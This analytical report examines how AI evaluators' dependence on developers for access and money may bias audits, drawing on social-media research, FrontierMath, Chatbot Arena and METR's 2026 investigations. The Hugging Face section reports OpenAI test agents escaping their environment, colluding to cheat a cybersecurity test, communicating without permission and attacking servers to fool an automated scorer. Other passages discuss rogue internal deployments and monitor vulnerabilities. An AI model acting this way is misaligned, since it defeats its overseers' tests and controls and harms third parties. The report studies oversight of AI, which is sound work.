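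The laboratory results are a poor reason for keeping auditors' dependence on developers for access secret. The advisers in the laboratory were anonymous and gave advice once, while an AI auditor has a reputation to protect and may have its findings compared with other auditors' findings about the same model. Disclosure also helps researchers measure bias. They could compare industry-funded drug trials with others only because most trials named their funders. Measuring bias in AI audits will require similar records of who received access and on what terms.

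### Rules on shares and fees

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no equity in the company they audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the same principle for evaluators. Such a ban removes a conflict that disclosure would only report. For example, an auditor who used to work for the developer being audited and kept $2 million of its shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 5 per cent, even if someone else paid for the audit.

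A rule that covers only lead auditors is too narrow, because junior staff may write the test questions and grade the answers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a broader rule, under which anyone with a financial interest in a company steps aside from evaluating it. This is also practical for people who can't sell their shares, as may happen when the company is private. It removes the conflict from the person's own work, though colleagues who know about the shares might still be somewhat reluctant to damage their value.

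Apollo Research generally charges its clients a market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules remove the direct reward for a favourable finding and limit the financial relationship to the contract. Apollo could still lose future contracts over an unfavourable finding. METR avoids this conflict by not accepting money from AI companies.

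Rules about an auditor's shares in a developer can also miss a developer's shares in the auditor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives the example of Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire is assessing a competitor of one of its own investors, and any bias might make its findings about OpenAI too harsh. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also points to a rule for American heart-disease guidelines that treats ties to a competitor as relevant. Panel members with such ties may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

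### Jobs and friendships

METR's handling of job offers, unlike its rule on company money, seems to rely at least partly on disclosure. Citing METR's disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the work for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had still recorded that no evaluator worked for Anthropic during the assessment. AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations, covers that kind of concurrent employment.

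Both statements can be true, but the second would reassure a reader more than it should. A job offer may be worth far more than an audit fee, and the evaluator can refuse the offer or leave the audit. If Bak-Coleman's account is right, METR reported a conflict that it could have removed by taking the evaluator off the assessment. METR might have lost someone it needed, but readers can't tell from the disclosure alone how much that person influenced the conclusions.

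Past jobs are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman, a severe critic of AI evaluators, is right that other fields look back further. The journal PNAS, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These would remove some of the conflict, as long as the person no longer holds shares and doesn't expect to return.

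A long ban on all former AI company employees becoming auditors could exclude many of the best evaluators, because the field has perhaps a few hundred specialists. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that AI companies and safety officials consider people from the leading labs well suited to evaluating models. Barring auditors from discussing jobs with a company during an audit and for a year afterwards would lose less expertise. Former employees could still become auditors, and current auditors would have less reason to please a future employer.

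Personal relationships are the least suited to a simple ban. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that if the METR staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standard for accountants, METR itself would probably have to step aside. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict.

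Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but that does not establish whether the two already expected the appointment during the investigation.

The laboratory evidence doesn't show how much personal ties matter. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between agents who had met the person they represented and agents who had not, but those meetings lasted only a few minutes. A general statement that audit staff have friends at AI companies is of limited use because readers can't tell whether those friends work on the system under review. For each audit, auditors could disclose the type of relationship and the person's role, and recuse staff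 with close family or romantic ties.

No comparable rule removes an auditor's dependence on the company for access. Anthropic's principles for evaluators also rule out financial or operational dependence, but its announcement describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which METR can't get anywhere else. METR can disclose this dependence. It can also recuse an evaluator who owns Anthropic shares or has a spouse at the company, but after replacing that evaluator, the whole team would still rely on Anthropic for access.

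## What happens when researchers rely on technology companies for data or money?

Researchers who study social media or test AI models often need help from the companies they study. In the best-known cases, the company had plenty of opportunity to influence the results, but there is much less evidence that it changed them. The clearest change was on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, where some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Studies run jointly with Meta, Facebook's owner, probably gave readers too good an impression of how well Facebook's feed normally filters out unreliable news, though there is no evidence that Meta intended this. A faulty data set from Facebook also changed published figures, but made the company look worse. Researchers' ties to social media companies and OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark are evidence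 only of an opportunity for bias.

### The 2020 election studies

In early 2020, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) proposed a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. They approached Social Science One, an organisation that helps outside academics study social media. Two of its committee chairs, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, recruited the rest of a 17-member academic team from its advisory committees.

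Researchers working with Meta could run experiments that would have been almost impossible without the company. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on about 35,000 users who agreed to deactivate their accounts. A random 27 per cent received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay away for one week. The longer absence had almost no effect on political polarisation or voter turnout.

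Another experiment, led by the political scientist Andrew Guess and two colleagues, replaced some users' algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the change increased content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 68.8 per cent. Users' political attitudes did not change significantly over the three months.

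*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's safeguards. Meta covered the research costs but paid the academics and their universities nothing for taking part, including for student assistants. The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Named academics had the final say over each paper. Meta could reject a study design for legal, privacy or practical reasons, but it publicly agreed not to block a paper because of its findings. It could review drafts, but could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations.

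These terms removed several of the powers that drug companies have used to hide bad results. Meta requested only minor changes to the paper by González-Bailón and colleagues. For example, the draft had said that Meta held no data on its users' race or ethnicity, and Meta asked the academics to say that it held limited data.

The academics took no money for this project, but many had separate financial ties to Meta. Nine of the 17 declared direct research funding from the company, and one owned its shares. All but one had attended an event where Meta paid for their food, travel or lodging. The team listed these ties in more detail than most papers do, so readers can take them into account.

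### "Independence by permission"

The team also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who was neither paid by Meta nor a member of the research team. Wagner watched more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In his *Science* commentary, "Independence by permission", he concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future collaborations. He explained why when Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

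Meta kept the raw data on individual users. Other academics have gained access to such data by becoming temporary employees of a platform, but this team had decided not to take Meta's money. Instead, its members reviewed code, watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, and repeated some analyses on data without identifying details. Refusing payment made the academics more financially independent, but it meant they had to rely more on Meta's staff to handle the data correctly.

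Meta also limited what the team could test. Some academics wanted to invent new feed designs that might reduce polarisation, but Meta would not allow it. The team could compare the existing feed with a simple alternative, such as showing the newest posts first, but couldn't find out whether Meta could have built something better.

The academics didn't always know what data they could ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, because another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything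 else.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, after telling Wagner they expected those papers to show the smallest effects. They had respectable reasons, since experiments are easier to analyse and top journals like them. But the order meant the first headlines in 2023 were mostly favourable to Meta. Wagner wrote in his commentary, as quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

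The academics controlled the papers but not how Meta described them. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasised the researchers' "full operational and intellectual independence" and quoted Wagner's summary of the findings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not cause harmful polarisation on their own. Wagner and *Science* objected that Clegg had gone beyond what the papers showed. The academics did persuade Meta not to release the statement before the papers came out.

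### The feed changed during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, reported that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, known as "break-glass" measures, to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess's experiment used that feed as its baseline, so the baseline changed while the experiment was running. Guess's published paper did not mention the changes.

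Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues' experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so 51 of its 91 days were in that period. They reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to 68.8 per cent more in the chronological feed (1 ÷ 1.688 ≈ 0.59).

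As a rough calculation, suppose the emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent on those 51 days and had no effect on the chronological feed. The average reduction over the whole experiment would be about 13 per cent. Without the changes, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (1 − 0.59/0.87), instead of 41 per cent. If the 24 per cent reduction had applied throughout the experiment, the difference without the changes would have been about 22 per cent.

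On these assumptions, Facebook's normal feed still filtered out some unreliable content, but less than readers of the paper would have thought. The calculation could be quite inaccurate because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of election misinformation may also have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers replied that their results applied to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. They said their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results, and they stood by its overall conclusions. This is a reasonable defence of the finding on political attitudes. If the emergency changes made the two groups' feeds differ more than usual in untrustworthy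 content, and the groups' attitudes still didn't diverge, the changes are unlikely to explain the lack of an effect. But the paper's general warning did not tell readers that the algorithm had changed partway through the study.

Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

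Outsiders still can't establish exactly what Meta changed, or when. González-Bailón and colleagues found that the number of widely shared posts rated as misinformation fell by about 90 per cent between July and December 2020. The academic authors asked Meta for more details of its emergency measures and did not get them, even though several of their co-authors worked at Meta. The team instead pieced together a timeline from public sources. They concluded that "as far as we can tell" the rules for ranking the feed did not significantly change. This is hard to reconcile with Bagchi and colleagues' account.

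In their 2025 letter *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer rejected the charge that the collaboration had let Meta control how researchers coded their variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifications makes findings harder to replicate.

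The collaboration's later work has mostly supported its early findings about attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that cut users' exposure to such sources by about 70 per cent and had no measurable effect on their attitudes. However, the experiment was part of the same project and took place during the same election, so it does not show what would happen under a different arrangement.

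Researchers can now run some experiments without a platform's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses one that reordered posts expressing hostility towards political opponents and did change how people felt about the other side. This result doesn't show that Meta's involvement caused the earlier null results, because the newer experiment took place on X, in a different year, and changed a different feature of the feed.

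### Half the users were missing

Social Science One also gave researchers a large Facebook data set showing how people interacted with links. Researchers had been using the data for two years when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed that it covered only about half of Facebook's US users. The data left out people who hadn't engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their political leanings.

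Feinberg reports in the Independent that the Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto found the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook published on its most popular content. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to a published paper, warning that its results described only half of US users.

The error made published figures less favourable to Facebook. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen and colleagues found that the error had exaggerated the share of clicks that went to fake news, so Facebook is unlikely to have introduced it to improve its image. They still found, after the correction, that the data set overstated this share by as much as four times, because it included only links with at least 100 public shares and fake news was more likely to reach that number.

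An AI auditor working from a developer's logs could make the same kind of error. The auditor could find a gap by comparing the logs with figures from another source, as Giglietto did, but only if such figures exist.

Even Bagchi and colleagues' criticism of the election study relied on data that Facebook supplied to researchers and has not updated since 2022. Researchers now have another way to get some platform data under European Union law.

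### Ties between researchers and platforms

The Meta collaboration published its members' financial ties, but much of the field does not. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, employment at one of them, or collaboration with their staff. They counted a tie only if it fell within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare interests.

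| What Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with at least one author tied to a company | 49% |
| Papers from which a reader could identify a tie | 20% |
| Papers that formally declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that had a tie anyway | 42% |
| Papers with an academic editor who had a tie | 35% |
| Named peer reviewers with a tie | 30% |

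None of the published papers disclosed the editors' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with such ties, but they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues define industry ties broadly. Collaboration was the most common tie, and a paper on Facebook could count because one of its authors had recently written an unrelated paper with a Microsoft employee. Such a tie is worth disclosing but is less worrying than a large grant from Meta. But the search also missed much of the funding. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They have not released their data because it would identify individuals, so others can't easily check the counts.

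Only about a fifth of the authors had any company tie, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, so a journal looking for an experienced reviewer without one would have few people to choose from. AI auditing could have the same problem because its specialist workforce is small.

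The study found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. It did not test whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions. The difference in topics resembles the pattern in Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise, which drew attention to what people do and away from the product. As with the tobacco reviews, though, companies may simply have supported scientists who already worked on such topics.

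### FrontierMath

AI companies also pay for the tests that measure their models. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch first disclosed after this announcement, in an updated version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

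Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted this was a mistake. He said Epoch had been unable to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3 and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed not to train its models on them, but the agreement was only verbal.

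In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent. That version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI may have given its model more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. Any of these could explain much of the gap between the two scores, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated.

FrontierMath is therefore a clear case of late disclosure and of an opportunity to distort a score, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI used the opportunity. Epoch has since published the terms of OpenAI's access and withheld the solutions to some problems. Outsiders can now check for misuse, because a model trained on the solutions OpenAI could see should do better on those problems than on the others. When Epoch tested a later OpenAI model on the hardest tier of problems in early 2026, the model did better on the problems whose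 solutions were withheld. That is reassuring, although the test covered only one model and a few dozen problems.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the Arena turns the votes into a ranking. The Arena depends on developers for new models, and developers want a high rank and the data from users' questions.

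*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the Arena let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

Chance alone would inflate the best of several scores. If a developer entered 27 identical models and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Under the Arena's scoring system, a model with a 20-point lead over a rival is expected to win about 53 per cent of their contests. That advantage is small but may be enough to move a model up a crowded ranking. Votes collected after release would gradually correct this inflation, but they would not remove the advantage of picking the version that best suits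 the Arena's voters.

Llama 4 shows how large that second advantage can be. Meta entered a version customised for conversation, which ranked second. When the Arena ranked the version that the public could download, it came 32nd. The Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened it. Meta's choice of version changed the published ranking, which misled readers who trusted it about the model they could use.

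Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 30 per cent between them. To estimate how much the data could help developers, they trained a model with varying amounts of it. Raising the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. This shows that developers could benefit considerably from the data, but it does not show that any particular company did.

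Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. They disclosed this, and most of their main claims concern counts that the operators were able to correct.

Ion Stoica, one of the Arena's founders, said the paper contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The Arena argued that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. It also said the paper understated the share of open models, but it agreed to work on a new method of choosing which models to show. Giving all developers an equal right to test privately would be fairer to them but would still bias every published score upwards. The objection to publishing scores for unreleased models is more persuasive, but the Arena could have reported how many versions each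 developer had tried.

The Arena became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors, and later began selling evaluations to AI developers. It now gets both models and revenue from the companies it ranks, so it has two reasons to stay on good terms with them.

### What developers and outsiders report

The broadest comparison so far, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025), reviewed 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations published after release, mostly by outsiders. It examined how thoroughly each covered subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions.

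Developers' reports on these subjects were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. But outsiders could not fill every gap, because only developers know where their training data came from, how they treated the workers who moderate content, and what training cost. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

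This looks like selective reporting, though developers may have written less about bias because they assumed outsiders would cover it. Reuel and colleagues compared how much each group reported, not whether developers got more favourable results for the same model.

No published study seems to have compared many lab-funded AI evaluations with independent ones of the same model on the same test, as Oostrom did for antidepressants. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 come close to such a comparison for a single model, but the model version, computing power and problem set may all have differed.

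## How has reliance on AI labs affected the evaluators they admit?

In 2026 METR carried out three large investigations with AI labs' cooperation. It took no payment for them, but each depended on models or records it could not have obtained elsewhere. METR has acknowledged making concessions to keep its relationships with the labs, and the labs limited what it could study or publish. METR has also published findings that the labs can't have welcomed, and nobody has shown that its need for access changed any of its main conclusions.

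Two of the three cases concerned AI inside the labs and the third concerned a cyberattack by AI agents during a test, so none was an audit of a product in public use. They are still relevant to monitoring after release, because an auditor of a released chatbot would need much the same things from the developer, including usage records, conversations with staff and permission to publish. Because no fees were involved, the cases also show dependence on access separately from dependence on money, which the drug trials could not do.

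| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Subject | AI agents used inside four companies | The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in an attack | How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Main material | Internal models and private company information | About 1,300 transcripts | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
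| Main limit | Companies could leave silently | OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

### Four companies that could leave silently

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

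METR was evidently still able to publish bad news about companies it relied on. It assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which a set of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March 2026, but could not have made it very resistant to security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

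However, until a company approved the release of its private information, it could have left the exercise without METR telling the public. There is no sign that any company left, but readers couldn't tell if one had. Suppose six companies joined such an exercise, and two left after learning from their private reports that their monitoring was poor. The public report would cover only the four companies with better monitoring, though every statement in it could be true. Unpublished drug trials cause the same problem, but researchers could at least find those trials in the FDA's files.

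METR also said its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note to readers. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

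Leaving out such claims may have done little harm, since a careful author would drop a weak and marginal claim about anyone. But if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that was favorable to a company, this was a mild form of selective reporting. Nobody outside METR can count the favorable and unfavorable claims it left out.

The lack of comparisons probably hurt readers more. METR had studied the internal models of four leading developers in the same month, which hardly any other outsider could have done. If one company's monitoring was much worse than the others', customers and regulators would want to know which company it was. Comparisons would also help readers judge whether an evaluator treats some companies more gently than others.

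We know about these concessions only because METR disclosed them. An evaluator that made the same concessions and said nothing would look more independent.

One reader commented under METR's online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of this exercise, which the companies had joined voluntarily. A company needs a credible outsider more after something has gone badly wrong, as OpenAI soon found.

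### What OpenAI left out of the investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day.

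METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had helped each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to get the test's answers, but the agents had already found a way to produce answers. METR and Redwood could establish the motive because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

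The agreement limited the investigators to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. By OpenAI's account, agents had been communicating without permission since May, and the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July.

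For monitoring, the most important question is why OpenAI took so long to notice the attack. According to Forlini, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. It admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope, so readers have only OpenAI's own account of why it was slow.

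The narrow scope may have been reasonable, since a short investigation can't cover everything, and Greenblatt described the limits openly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions that METR and Redwood also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Outsiders therefore examined part of what the incident investigation had left out, but not why the monitoring failed that month.

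### The dismissals at OpenAI

Just over a month after those reports appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

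OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the specific allegations. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The three researchers dispute this account. Korbak says that OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says that OpenAI cited Wang's access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and Wang had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their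 dealings with METR.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Of the three, only Korbak reports being told that communication with METR was the reason, and an employee could in principle mishandle information while talking to an auditor.

The dismissals could make METR's work harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees now know that METR's main contact lost their job, but OpenAI has not publicly explained which disclosures it considered improper. A cautious employee might answer METR's exact questions and volunteer nothing else, which is how former Meta employees described that company's dealings with academics. METR would then learn less even if its formal access stayed the same. This is plausible, but nobody has measured whether it has happened.

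The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI named its embedded assessors the following month, so it did not exclude outsiders entirely.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic examined a single company in more depth. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a person-year in total. Bot Mutiny reports that they reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

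Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

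The main public evidence of the acceleration is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's judgement that the acceleration was about twofold also rests on evidence that readers can't see.

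Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

These gaps affect some of METR's most important findings. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so readers can't check which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

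The estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

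Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone would make progress about 46 per cent faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), while doubling both labour and compute would make it twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but researchers also use a lot of compute for experiments. Settling the disagreement would probably require internal records that few outsiders have seen.

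Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did this midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. So there is no evidence that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But cancelling a check can leave readers with less information than a redaction does, because the evaluator never gets a result.

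The evaluator who had been in job talks with Anthropic declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. This makes the conflict less worrying than it first appeared. A reviewer can correct a generous interpretation but will find it harder to notice a question the evaluator never asked.

It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. Evidence of rapid progress may impress customers and investors, but may also encourage regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The finding is therefore a weak test of whether METR would contradict the company that gave it access.

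In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### Anthropic's letter to Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked why parts of it were redacted. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers (White, 2026).

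White refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

If METR published a method that speeds up AI research, competitors could copy it, and people who worry about the pace of AI development would have particular reason to object. That is a serious reason to keep the information from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models and can take evidence in private. White did not offer the committee a private briefing.

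Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. Comparing the redacted report with no report seems a reasonable way to judge METR's decision to publish, since even the redacted version told the public more than it would otherwise have known. But the redactions prevent anyone else outside Anthropic from checking METR's reading of the evidence, so a softened finding or an honest mistake is less likely to be caught.

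### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence that relying on AI labs for access has not silenced METR. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

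METR's main criticisms concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. It thought the survey had too few respondents and that the answer choices weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR went on to examine this possibility that autumn.

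Anthropic was expected to revise its report, so METR updated its review to match the planned changes. METR published both versions of its review and recommended that readers use the original. Anthropic could therefore correct its report without erasing the record of what had been wrong with it.

These reviews did not always cover Anthropic's decisions about what to keep private. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed each of Anthropic's five redactions in a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which the February report relied.

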